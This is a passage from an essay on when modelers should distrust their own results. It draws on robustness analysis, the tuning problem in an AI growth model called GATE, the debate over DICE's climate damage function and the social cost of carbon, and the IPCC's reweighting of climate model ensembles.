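The ecologist Richard Levins defended such lessons in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), arguing that no manageable model can be as general, realistic and precise as its builder would like. He preferred to give up precision and accept results of the form "more of this leads to less of that". To check that a result did not depend on a particular simplification, he studied the same problem with several models that simplified it differently. He regarded the models as "independent lies" and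 looked for truth in the results they shared.

A classic example, which Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through, concerns predators and prey. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate at which predators catch prey, and b the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. The prey population cycles endlessly around an average of V = m/(ab), and the predator population around an average of P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so on average it leaves more prey and fewer predators, which makes the problem worse if the prey are the pests.

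The model is unrealistic because only predators limit the prey. Replacing r with r(1 − V/K) in the first equation adds a limit K, set for example by the food supply, and the endless cycles disappear. The table shows the averages for r = 0.5, m = 0.25, a = 0.01, b = 0.2 and K = 500, with a pesticide that kills an extra 10% of each species per unit of time.

| Model | Prey before | Prey after | Predators before | Predators after |
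|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on prey | 125 | 175 | 50 | 40 |
| Limit on prey | 125 | 175 | 38 | 26 |

Someone who trusted the simpler model's numbers would overestimate the predator population by a third before spraying and by about half afterward, but the lesson about spraying still holds after the correction.

Some lessons from a model no longer hold when its assumptions change. Levins gives the example of a theorem that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations. Adding one term for deaths from outside predators can reverse this result. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), where K is the carrying capacity, r is the natural growth rate and p is the extra death rate. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, raising r from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the population from 500 to 800.

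Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that comparing models can't replace evidence. If at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply is true. But usually they are all false, and then their agreement doesn't prove that what they imply is true. Levins replied that scientists use observation to choose the core that the models share and to test the predictions.

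Weisberg takes a middle position. He argues that agreement among models shows that if their shared structure is present, the result follows, other things being equal. Showing that the real world has that structure takes separate evidence. All of GATE's add-ons keep the assumption that AI can eventually do every task, so their agreement can't support that assumption.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) explains why agreement on a false result would be a strange coincidence for bathroom scales but not for models. If several scales from different makers all show 300 pounds, the best explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds, because the weight causes the readings. Future growth doesn't cause anything in a growth model. Models with different false assumptions might agree for many reasons, and in AI forecasting one reason is that their builders borrow each other's inputs.

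Modelers who reject a model's number can still rely on its lesson only if the lesson holds under every plausible correction that would fix the number. If the problem with GATE is only that its planner spends too much too early, the correction delays automation but doesn't change the link between automation and growth. If GATE lets plenty of one kind of work make up too easily for a shortage of another, the correction weakens that link. Suppose the share of tasks AI can do rises from 30% to 50% in five years, AI labor on those tasks is unlimited, and displaced workers move to other tasks. With capital held fixed, the extra labor adds about 12% a year to output at the default setting of ρ, which controls how easily one kind of work substitutes for another. It adds 5% at the most pessimistic value the builders allow and 30% at the most optimistic.

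A modeler who can't say which assumption is wrong doesn't know how much of the lesson remains. Even 5% annual growth would exceed the world economy's recent rate, so a modest version of the lesson survives this correction if automation really moves that fast, but the explosive version does not.

Some of a model's lessons deserve more trust than its numbers because they depend on fewer assumptions. By the earlier arithmetic, if a number depends on forty assumptions that are each 84% likely to be sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about one in a thousand. For a lesson that depends on only five of them, the chance is 42%. Modelers can find out how few assumptions a lesson depends on by testing it against many versions of the model.

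### The tuning problem

Adding frictions to a model until its result looks plausible has a problem, which is that modelers can stop when the result matches what they already believed. Suppose a model predicts 23% growth, and there is a list of realistic frictions that each cut the result by 30%. Adding them one at a time gives 16%, 11%, 8%, 5.5% and 3.9%. A skeptic who expects about 4% adds five frictions and stops, satisfied that the model is now realistic. A colleague who expects 11% stops after two.

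Modelers who refuse to tune a model whose result they reject are left with a number that nobody believes, as Potlogea and Ho found when they left their add-ons out of the default run. Tuning is worse, because readers can't tell how much of the tuned number came from the builder's opinion. The untuned number is visibly strange, so readers are likely to question it.

Adding detail doesn't solve the problem either. Thompson and Smith warn that extra detail can make a complex model less accurate, and that adding the missing mechanism after every surprise doesn't make its forecasts reliable. Their example is the standard economic models used by central banks, which often left out the financial sector before the banking crisis of 2007 and 2008. Adding banks afterward prepares a model for a similar crisis, but not necessarily for a different one.

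A builder can still improve a model without tuning it to an opinion, for example by replacing GATE's planned investment for 2025 with what companies actually spent. Adjusting the model until its growth in 2027 looks sensible would instead fit it to a guess. A model that matches past data can still be wrong about the future, because two errors can cancel in the past and stop canceling later, but at least other people can check the match.

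Where no such data exist, the modeler can set the size of each friction from direct evidence, such as how long displaced workers take to find new jobs, before seeing how it changes the result. It also helps to search as hard for omitted forces that would speed growth up as for those that would slow it, and to publish the output after each addition. A modeler who still doubts the result should include that doubt in the overall forecast, as an adjustment of a stated size that readers who disagree can remove.

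### When surprise is a good reason to reject a result

A modeler can reasonably reject a surprising result when there is evidence against it from outside the model. Records of what companies spent in 2025 refute GATE's figure of $25 trillion. The lack of a precedent is weaker evidence, especially against a model of something new. World output has never grown by 23% in a year, but the model was built to explore whether AI will change that, so rejecting the result on the historical pattern alone assumes the answer.

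Selective checking is a subtler way to protect an opinion. Suppose a hundred teams estimate a quantity whose true value is 10. Sixty get it right, twenty mistakenly get 15, and twenty mistakenly get 5, so the average is 10. If everyone expects a low answer, only the teams that got 15 look for errors. Fixing those errors lowers the average to 9, so the corrections make the overall estimate worse even though each one is valid.

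If GATE's builders decided that 23% was wrong because ρ was too high, they would also have to lower their confidence in every other result that depends on ρ, including the claim that the world invests too little in AI. Someone who rejects the 23% but stays equally confident in those other results is probably just keeping an earlier opinion.

Modelers can test themselves by writing down, before the first run, what they expect and what result would change their minds. Someone who would treat any growth rate above 15% as proof of a broken model can't learn anything about growth from a result above that rate. Potlogea and Ho pass at least part of this test, since building GATE shifted their view of very fast growth.

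## The dispute over climate-economy models

Economists have argued about models of the climate and the economy for more than thirty years, compared with less than two for GATE. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus, 2011) dates the first such models to the 1970s. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which William Nordhaus of Yale University began building around 1990 and which helped him win a Nobel prize. Governments have used its results even though critics call one of its main equations guesswork and Nordhaus himself trusts that equation only within limits.

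### Inside DICE

DICE, like GATE, has an imaginary planner who makes decisions for the whole world. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the version called DICE-2023. World output in each five-year period is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

where K is capital, L is labor and A is the level of technology. Λ is the share of output that people spend on cutting emissions, and Ω is the share that warming destroys.

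Producing output releases carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases. These build up in the atmosphere and trap heat, and the warming lowers output through Ω. The planner can weaken this loop by cutting a share μ of emissions, which costs

Λ = θ · μ^2.6

The cost of cutting all emissions at once, θ, is 11% of output in 2020. Cutting half of them costs only 1.8%, because each further cut costs more than the last. By 2100 θ falls to 2.7%, so the planner has a reason to cut slowly at first and faster later.

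Most of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide comes decades after someone emits it, so the planner also needs a discount rate to compare future harm with present costs. The *social cost of carbon* is the total harm from one extra ton, converted into today's money. The table shows how strongly this cost depends on the discount rate in DICE-2023.

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of harm in a century | Social cost of carbon in 2020, per ton |
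|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.76 | $32 |
| 4% | $1.98 | $49 |
| 3% | $5.20 | $87 |
| 2% | $13.80 | $176 |
| 1% | $37 | $485 |

Barrage and Nordhaus prefer a discount rate that starts at 4.5% and declines over time. At that rate, if today's policies continue, the social cost of carbon is $66 a ton and the world warms to 3.6 °C above preindustrial levels by 2100. Under the planner's best policy, warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, which would require a worldwide carbon price that rises from $6 a ton to $115 by 2050.

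The best temperature in DICE has changed between versions. It was 0.2 °C higher in the 2016 version than in the 2013 one, according to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), an earlier draft of the DICE-2023 paper, lists a significantly lower best temperature among the main changes. That draft put it at 2.7 °C, and a year of revisions lowered it to 2.6 °C.

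These shifts are less dramatic than they look, because the planner loses very little by missing the best temperature. The best policy is worth $120 trillion more than current policy, and holding warming to 2 °C is worth $107 trillion more. The gap of about $12 trillion is 0.2% of the value of all future consumption. Modest changes in the assumptions can therefore move the best temperature a long way. *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* found best temperatures from 1.1 to 3.5 °C by varying the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions. DICE supports the claim that the world is cutting emissions too little much more firmly than it supports any particular target.

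### How much warming costs

The equation at the center of the dispute is the damage function, which turns warming into lost output. In DICE-2023 it is

Ω = 0.003467 · T²

where T is warming in degrees Celsius. At 3 °C the loss is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1% of output. At 6 °C it is 0.003467 × 36, or 12.5%.

The 3.1% has three parts. Studies of particular kinds of damage, such as lost harvests, contribute 1.6 percentage points. A single study of tipping points, changes in the climate system that are hard to reverse, adds 1 point. The last half point is what Barrage and Nordhaus call a "judgmental adjustment" for effects that the studies leave out or can't yet measure. Modelers of AI timelines usually make such adjustments after running the model, but Barrage and Nordhaus build this one into the equation, where it changes every result. They state its size, so a reader can remove it.

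Squaring T is also a choice. It makes all three parts four times as large at 6 °C as at 3 °C, including the half point that the authors chose by judgment.

In the 2023 draft, Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on this equation for large temperature increases, because they had fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C and have very little evidence beyond that. They argue that the limit is acceptable because their scenarios stay in this range for the first hundred years. But the model runs for centuries, and in the draft's current-policy scenario warming reaches 5.4 °C by 2150. The social cost of carbon for that scenario therefore includes some damage from temperatures the warning covers, although discounting reduces its effect.

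Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, examined the same weakness in an older version of DICE. In Weitzman (2010), *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, he kept its equation and added a term that hardly matters at low temperatures and dominates at high ones:

Ω = 1 − 1 / (1 + 0.002388 T² + 0.000005075 T^6.754)

He chose the two new numbers so that the loss would be 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C. The table compares his function with two versions of DICE.

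| Warming | DICE, 2008 version | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 °C | 5.6% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 12.5% | 50% |

Weitzman's damage function gives slightly lower losses than the one in DICE-2023 up to 3 °C of warming, but four times the losses at 6 °C. The world has not yet warmed by 2 °C, so researchers cannot distinguish the two functions by measuring the damage so far.

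Weitzman admitted that his own reference points, 6 °C and 12 °C, were arbitrary. He proposed a 50% loss at 6 °C because experts expected warming of around that level to trigger about three of five major tipping points. He proposed the 99% loss at 12 °C because, at about that temperature, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat could sometimes kill people within hours. Above 4 °C, he wrote, "anybody's guess here is as good as mine". He meant his function as a stress test of whether the economics of climate change depends on the guess.

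### When rare disasters dominate

Weitzman's test also needed a probability for each temperature. He took three probability distributions for *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. All three gave a 50% chance of a sensitivity above 3 °C and a 15% chance of one above 4.5 °C, and they differed mainly in the upper tail, the range of very high values. The chance of a sensitivity above 10 °C was 1.4% in the distribution with the fattest tail, 0.1% in the middle one and less than one in a million in the thinnest.

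He then assumed that all the damage arrives at once, 150 years from now, and discounted it at 6% a year, so a dollar of harm then is worth about a hundredth of a cent today. With the DICE function, the loss was close to zero even if greenhouse gases reached 1,000 parts per million, more than three times the preindustrial level. With his steeper function and the middle distribution, keeping them at 550 parts per million instead of letting them rise to 750 was worth about 41% of world consumption.

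The reason is how his utility function treats extreme poverty. In his formula, a 1% chance of losing 99% of consumption in 150 years is as bad as giving up about 10% of consumption forever, starting today, while a 1% chance of losing half is as bad as giving up less than a hundredth of 1%. Almost all the value of cutting emissions comes from the worst outcomes, which are also the ones economists know least about.

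Weitzman had made the general argument in a 2009 paper, and economists call its result the dismal theorem. If people dislike risk and the chance of disaster falls too slowly as the disaster gets worse (a "fat tail"), society should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid the worst cases. The result is sensitive to its assumptions. Weitzman's 2010 calculation needs an arbitrary limit of 18 °C on warming, and Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, has shown that a fat tail alone need not make cutting emissions very valuable. The chance of extreme warming and the damage it does must both be large enough.

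### "Completely made up"

In *Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2013) attacked the whole method, calling the models' damage functions "completely made up, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". Charles Jones later described his own figures for extinction risk as "completely made up", but he was presenting them as examples, while governments were using the damage functions to judge regulations.

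Pindyck thinks that nobody has a theory of what the damage function should look like, and that the data come from small changes in temperature over short periods. Modelers therefore choose numbers that match common opinion about the damage from 2 to 4 °C of warming. Pindyck found circular reasoning in one case. Nordhaus had supported his damage estimate with a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which put losses at 1–5% of output for 4 °C, but the IPCC had taken that range from a survey of several integrated assessment models.

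It is also uncertain whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. In DICE it lowers the level, but Pindyck cites evidence from 136 countries that high temperatures slow growth. Slower growth compounds, so if warming cut growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, output would be about 9% lower after a hundred years.

The discount rate gave him another target. A standard formula sets it at

R = δ + η · g

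where δ is how much less people value the welfare of later generations, η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Nordhaus's 2008 choices of δ = 1.5% and η = 2 give 5.5% when g is 2%. The British economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for a δ close to zero and used an η of 1, which gives about 2%. Nordhaus got a social cost of carbon of around $20 or less, and Stern got more than $200. Differences in their other assumptions added to the gap. Pindyck concluded that modelers can get almost any result they want, and he quoted a colleague who said, "I can make a model tie my shoe laces."

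Some modelers respond to such uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2017) argues that this "would buy us nothing" when the key relationships are unknown. Pindyck's reason, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), is that economists don't know the right equations, let alone the right distributions for their parameters. He would rather change a few key parameters one at a time and show what happens, because readers can follow that.

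Stern shares Pindyck's doubts about damage functions but argues that they probably understate the real losses, because they leave out a range of possible effects, including catastrophic ones. Barrage and Nordhaus concede part of this, noting that the studies behind their estimate generally omit the loss of species, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

The history of DICE also supports Stern's view. Between the 2016 and 2023 versions, the estimated loss at 3 °C from the studies alone rose from 1.2% to 1.6%, and the 2023 version added another percentage point for tipping points. The 1992 version, rerun with today's method, gives a social cost of carbon of $18, compared with $61 in the 2023 draft. If economists expect the estimates to keep rising, they should raise them now, by the rule Joe Carlsmith applied to his own estimate of AI risk. The half-point adjustment partly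 does this, but it is smaller than the combined increase from the 2023 update.

The omissions do not all bias DICE's results in the same direction, though. The model assumes that every country joins one efficient climate policy in 2025, which makes cutting emissions look cheaper than it will be. A more realistic cost would raise the model's optimal temperature, while higher damage would lower it.

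### Why the modelers kept their models

Gilbert Metcalf of Tufts University and James Stock of Harvard accept much of Pindyck's description but reject his conclusion. Their 2017 paper, *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, starts from what a regulator has to do. An agency that sets fuel standards for cars has to compare costs with benefits, and leaving out climate harm amounts to valuing it at zero, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong.

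In his reply to Pindyck, John Weyant of Stanford argues that most of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge and little of it from the models. If nobody knows how bad 5 °C of warming would be, discarding the DICE model won't help anyone find out. He agrees that modelers should better report how uncertain their results are.

Barrage and Nordhaus see little point in trying to copy the real world in full. They think a small model can show the trade-off between consumption today and consumption later more clearly than a detailed one. This is a good defense of DICE as a tool for understanding, but simplicity doesn't make the model's estimates right, and a regulator who puts $66 into a cost-benefit analysis is relying on that number.

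Pindyck would instead leave out most of the model. He would ask economists and climate scientists for a plausible range of catastrophes and their probabilities, then calculate how much preventing them would be worth. He compares this with the Cold War, when analysts had no data on the chance of a nuclear exchange but could still estimate the benefits of arms control.

To illustrate such a calculation with invented numbers, suppose experts see a 5% chance that, 50 years from now, the world will permanently lose a fifth of its output. If output is $110 trillion today and grows by 2% a year, eliminating this risk is worth about $20 trillion at a discount rate of 4%, and about $67 trillion at 3%. The calculation is short enough to check by hand, which is an advantage over DICE. But it is still a model that depends on guesses about damage and the discount rate, the inputs that Pindyck criticized.

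Metcalf and Stock object mainly to having a panel of experts settle on an official figure. Many of the leading experts have spent years building integrated assessment models, so they would bring the models' results to the panel unless the rules excluded them. Other people could not reproduce the panel's reasoning. Governments also tend to balance such panels by political viewpoint. If the panel could not use the models, a court might find its figure "arbitrary and capricious", which is grounds for striking down a rule.

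They also think Pindyck puts too much weight on catastrophe. Ordinary warming is very likely to do serious harm to poor countries within decades, and a figure based only on unlikely disasters would leave that harm out.

The disagreement is narrower than the tone of this exchange suggests. Pindyck wants action on climate change as a form of insurance. In 2013 he supported a carbon tax that would start at the official US figure of $21 or $33 a ton, which came from the models he had just called close to useless. He didn't think the figure was accurate, but he thought it was politically acceptable and would establish that carbon emissions have a cost, and that later governments could correct the figure.

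### How a disputed number became a rule

US agencies at first put no dollar value on the harm from carbon emissions. In 2006 the agency that regulates fuel economy decided that the harm was too uncertain to count. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, writing that the value "is certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a ton, the average of $14, an estimate of the worldwide harm, and zero, its low estimate for the United States alone.

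In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group of several departments to produce one official figure. The group used DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND. It ran each model on five scenarios for growth and emissions, with 10,000 random draws of climate sensitivity for each scenario. This produced 150,000 results for each discount rate, which the group averaged, weighting every model and scenario equally.

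Metcalf and Stock point out that by giving the three models equal weight, the group took no position on which was better. In practice, equal weights treat all three as equally credible. FUND consistently gave lower damage estimates than the other two, and the group didn't explain why. The group drew climate sensitivity at random but left each model's damage function in its original form, so most of the uncertainty that Pindyck considered important entered the result only through the differences between the three models.

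The discount rate affected the estimate more than anything else the group could vary. Its 2016 update put the harm from a ton emitted in 2020 at $12 with a 5% rate, $42 with 3% and $62 with 2.5%. The group published all three but treated 3% as central, and $42 became the number most people quoted.

The social cost of carbon then came up in court and in Congress. In 2014 a federal judge canceled the government's approval of a coal mine expansion in Colorado because officials had counted the climate harm as zero when an official method for estimating it was available. A bill introduced in the Senate that year would have set a carbon fee at $42. Even so, Metcalf and Stock knew of no major regulation for which the social cost of carbon had been the deciding factor.

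In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its reports, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* recounts. President Biden revived it in 2021. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency published a new central estimate of $190 a ton, using new damage estimates and a discount rate of about 2%. The lower rate accounts for much of the increase, since lowering it from 3% to 2% doubles the DICE-2023 figure. Barrage and Nordhaus found that the agency's draft estimates were close to their own at the same discount rate.

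Trump reversed the policy again in January 2025. He disbanded the group a second time, withdrew its estimates and told the agency to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions altogether. The energy think tank NCEA (2025) notes that some states also use such figures.

If Pindyck's criticism means the models can't support an estimate of $190, it also means they can't support an estimate of zero, which is the value an agency in effect uses when it stops counting the harm.

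### The retraction of December 2025

While the modelers argued, other economists tried to replace guesses about damage with statistical estimates. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a widely noticed study in *Nature*. They used four decades of data from about 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in temperature and rainfall affect growth, and projected the effects forward. Woodward and Ballard (2025) report in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted* that the study projected a 62% loss of world output by 2100.

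Other researchers found that faulty economic data for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 had distorted this figure, and that without Uzbekistan the projected loss fell to 23%. *Nature* published two critiques. The Potsdam team told Retraction Watch (2025) that it broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected its data and method.

The team released a revised analysis in August 2025, which Potsdam Institute's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) presented as a response to the feedback. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction. The authors retracted the paper on December 3 and planned to submit a new version, according to Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). Pielke complains in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism* that the retraction came more than 18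 months after the journal first learned of serious flaws.

By then, central banks were using the paper widely, according to Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025). EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had just based new estimates of climate damage on it.

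The episode weakens the hope that more data will soon settle the damage function. The study had far more data than the models Pindyck criticized, yet a few years of bad figures from one small economy nearly tripled its headline result. The episode doesn't show that damage is low, since the 23% estimated without those figures is still about five times the 4.4% that DICE-2023 gives for 2100 under current policies, although the two use different emissions scenarios. The gap comes partly from disagreement over whether warming lowers output once or slows its growth for years.

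Outsiders could find the error because the result came from data they could examine and reanalyze. They could not have checked Weitzman's 50% loss at 6 °C this way, because he assumed it.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

DICE and GATE both have a planner, and the builders of both had to choose the shape of an important equation with little evidence from the range where it matters most. That range is warming above 4 °C for DICE, and an economy in which AI does most of the work for GATE. DICE's best policy and GATE's default run also both assume that the world changed course in 2025, which it did not.

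Nordhaus stands by DICE's main results. He and Barrage present the model's optimal policy as a benchmark, and they express their doubts in the equations or in a warning about the range over which the equations hold. Most of the outright disbelief in DICE comes from critics. GATE's own builders rejected its headline number, so readers can't use the builders' confidence to judge that number.

DICE also contains physics that other scientists have tested separately, though that field has its own long history of discounting models. The 1992 version projected 1.17 °C of warming by 2015, within a few hundredths of a degree of the figure in later versions. Its economic projection was much worse. It put world output in 2015 at $42 trillion, compared with $118 trillion in DICE-2023, partly because Nordhaus later changed how he converted currencies. Barrage and Nordhaus call the record of output projections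 "a complete disaster". Growth models of AI consist mostly of the kind of economics that failed in DICE, combined with computing trends that are only a few decades old.

AI modelers will find out sooner than climate economists how far off their forecasts were. GATE's default run predicts 23% growth for next year. DICE projects that, on current policies, warming won't reach 3 °C until the late 2070s, so Nordhaus's estimate that such warming would reduce output by 3.1% will go untested for half a century.

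## How the UN climate panel discounts its own simulations

DICE reduces the climate to a few equations. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, relies on much larger simulations of the atmosphere, oceans and ice, which research centers around the world run on supercomputers. The science behind these simulations is better tested than any damage function, but the IPCC doesn't take their results at face value either. In 2013 it gave the range of projected warming a lower probability than the simulations implied, and in 2021 it changed the projected warming itself.

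### What an ensemble measures

An *ensemble* is a set of different models run on the same question. Every six to seven years, climate centers run their models on a common set of emissions scenarios and pool the results in a project called CMIP. The IPCC's 2013 report used about 40 models from the fifth round, CMIP5.

The spread of the 40 results is not a probability distribution, so an outcome in 4 of the 40 models does not necessarily have a 10% chance. Collins, Knutti and colleagues (2013) explain in *Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the 2013 report, that centers contribute whatever models they have, so their models are a "neither random nor systematic" sample of the reasonable ways to simulate the climate. Some models share code, and all of them may leave out a process that turns out to matter, such as the release of methane from frozen deposits, or get the same process wrong. Collins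 and colleagues therefore use *model spread* for the range of results in an ensemble and *model uncertainty* for doubt about how well the models represent the real climate.

In *Future Global Climate*, a chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, Lee, Marotzke and colleagues describe a test of how much shared code affects the combined results of climate models. Researchers counted CMIP5 models with the same atmosphere or ocean component as one model. This moved the average and range of global warming by much less than 0.1 °C, but it substantially changed how far the models agreed about El Niño.

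Errors that all the models share are harder to find, because comparing the models can't reveal them. The Earth now absorbs more energy than it gives off, and this surplus warms the planet. According to Eos, an earth science magazine, the surplus is almost double what climate models predicted, possibly because the models misrepresent the pattern of sea surface temperatures or the effect of airborne particles.

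Scientists can also vary the settings of a single model, much as in a Monte Carlo simulation. This is more systematic than using a multi-model ensemble, but it mainly explores parameter uncertainty and can produce different distributions.

### The 2013 downgrade

The IPCC's authors express probabilities in fixed phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
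| Likely | At least 66% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The panel often adds a level of confidence to its findings, from very low to very high, which rises with the amount of evidence and the agreement among sources.

In the highest-emissions scenario of 2013, the models warmed by an average of 3.7 °C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100, with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. Collins and colleagues assumed a normal distribution, which gives a range for the middle 90% of

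3.7 ± 1.64 × 0.7, or about 2.6 to 4.8 °C

The IPCC would normally call a 90% range "very likely", but it called the 90% range of warming from its simulations only "likely". That label allows up to a 34% chance that the real warming falls outside the range, rather than 10%.

The change matters most for extreme outcomes. If the distribution is still normal and centered on 3.7 °C, but only 66% of it lies between 2.6 and 4.8 °C, the 90% range widens to 1.8 to 5.6 °C, and the chance of more than 5.5 °C of warming rises from about 0.4% to about 6%. These figures illustrate how large the discount could be, since the IPCC did not specify a distribution and "likely" also allows a probability above 66%.

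Collins and colleagues gave several reasons for labeling the models' 90% range for temperature "likely". CMIP5 was not designed to cover the full range of uncertainty. They also compared the models with separate evidence, including temperature records, on the *transient response*, the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, before the oceans have finished warming. That evidence gave a "likely" range similar to the models' 90% range. Under high emissions, warming by 2100 depends mainly on the transient response, so they gave the temperature range the same label. Doubt about how strongly greenhouse gases and other pollutants heat the planet was a further reason to prefer "likely".

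The panel applied this reasoning only to global temperature, and only from about 2050 to 2100. Its confidence in the reasoning was high for the end of the century and medium for mid-century. The panel also discounted some of the models' other results. In a scenario with moderate emissions, 79% of the models showed warming of more than 2 °C above the 1850–1900 level, but the panel called this outcome only "more likely than not".

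### Models that run hot

The next round of models, CMIP6, caused a different problem because their climate sensitivity ranged from below 2 °C to above 5 °C. CLEX (2021), an Australian climate research center, compared them with a likely range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C that other researchers had derived from several kinds of evidence, and found five models below it and 17 above it.

The IPCC based its own estimate of climate sensitivity on physical processes, the temperature record and past climates. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C. It plotted the new models' sensitivities beside this estimate for comparison but did not use them directly as evidence.

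Lee and colleagues then combined two methods to project warming. The first averaged the results of three published studies that used past temperatures to correct the models. One of these studies used an *emergent constraint*, a relationship across models between something scientists can measure and something they want to predict. For example, if the models that simulate the most warming in recent decades also project the most warming by 2100, scientists can use the measured warming to judge which part of the models' range is most plausible.

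The second method used a simple energy model, which Lee and colleagues set to match the assessed sensitivity and transient response. Its logic fits in one line. If extra greenhouse gases add F watts per square meter of heating, each degree of warming sends α watts back to space, and the oceans absorb another κ watts per degree, then warming is approximately

T = F / (α + κ)

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre. For each degree of warming, the planet radiates 1.33 more watts per square metre to space (α) and the oceans absorb another 0.89 (κ). The planet therefore warms by 1.8 °C while the oceans are still absorbing heat, which is the IPCC's best estimate of the transient climate response. Once the oceans stop absorbing heat, κ no longer applies and warming reaches 3 °C, the IPCC's best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity.

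Each method counted for half of the final projection. The table compares that projection with the raw ensemble, giving warming in °C from 1995–2014 to 2081–2100.

| Emissions | Average of all models | Middle 90% of models | IPCC's central estimate | IPCC's "very likely" range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.2 | 0.6–2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Intermediate | 2.0 | 1.4–3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2–2.6 |
| High | 3.1 | 2.2–4.7 | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 |
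| Very high | 4.0 | 2.7–5.7 | 3.5 | 2.4–4.8 |

The 2013 downgrade was close to a caveat, because it kept the models' central estimate and reduced confidence in the range around it. The 2021 method also moved the central estimate, so the IPCC now disbelieved the raw result in the stronger sense. It was more confident in the corrected range than it had been in the 2013 range, and called it "very likely". For most other quantities, including rainfall, it kept the 2013 rule.

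The panel kept the models that warm too fast. To map the effects of 2 °C of warming, scientists can take each model's results from the time when it reaches 2 °C, whether that is in 2040 or 2070, so these models can still contribute. A 2021 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, objected to the claim that the new ensemble "runs hot", since only some of its models do.

Many other researchers kept averaging all the models. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature* by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, urged them to follow the IPCC and weight models by how well they match other evidence. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* cites a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans from 18 °C of warming by 2300. The IPCC's likely range for 2300 under very high emissions is 6.6 to 14.1 °C.

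The advice is harder to follow for researchers who study local floods or heatwaves, because they need daily weather from particular models, and the IPCC's corrected projection covers only global temperature. Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) disagreed with the advice itself in a reply in *Nature*, *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. There is a good case for keeping the hot models when preparing for the worst. Lee and colleagues considered warming above their range very unlikely but could not exclude it, and such warming would account for most of the expected damage if Weitzman was right about the costs of extreme warming.

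### When the yardstick is wrong

Correcting models with past temperatures works only if those temperatures reflect the long-term trend. In 2026 Gergana Gyuleva of ETH Zurich and colleagues argued that the temperatures used in earlier studies did not. Their paper, *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, removes natural swings such as El Niño and La Niña from the record. Aris (2026) reports in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* that these swings held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period earlier studies had used to evaluate the models. Gyuleva's team also compared the models with satellite measurements of the Earth's energy surplus.

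The models that did well on both tests had a transient response of 1.9 to 2.6 °C, with a best estimate of 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C. If that estimate is right, the same emissions would cause about 25% more warming than the IPCC's figure implies. Aris goes too far in presenting this as proof that the discarded models were right. Gyuleva told him that the result needs confirmation from other sources, and Drew Shindell of Duke University was not yet convinced that the satellite trends are a good test of models.

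In 2013 the IPCC chose the five models that best matched observed Arctic sea ice, but later research showed that natural variability had distorted the comparison. The panel also lowered its warming forecast for 2016–2035 below what the models implied, because some models seemed to respond too strongly to pollution. The 2021 report raised projected near-term warming by 0.1 to 0.2 °C, which Lee and colleagues note is the same size as the earlier cut.

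### A judgment without a formula

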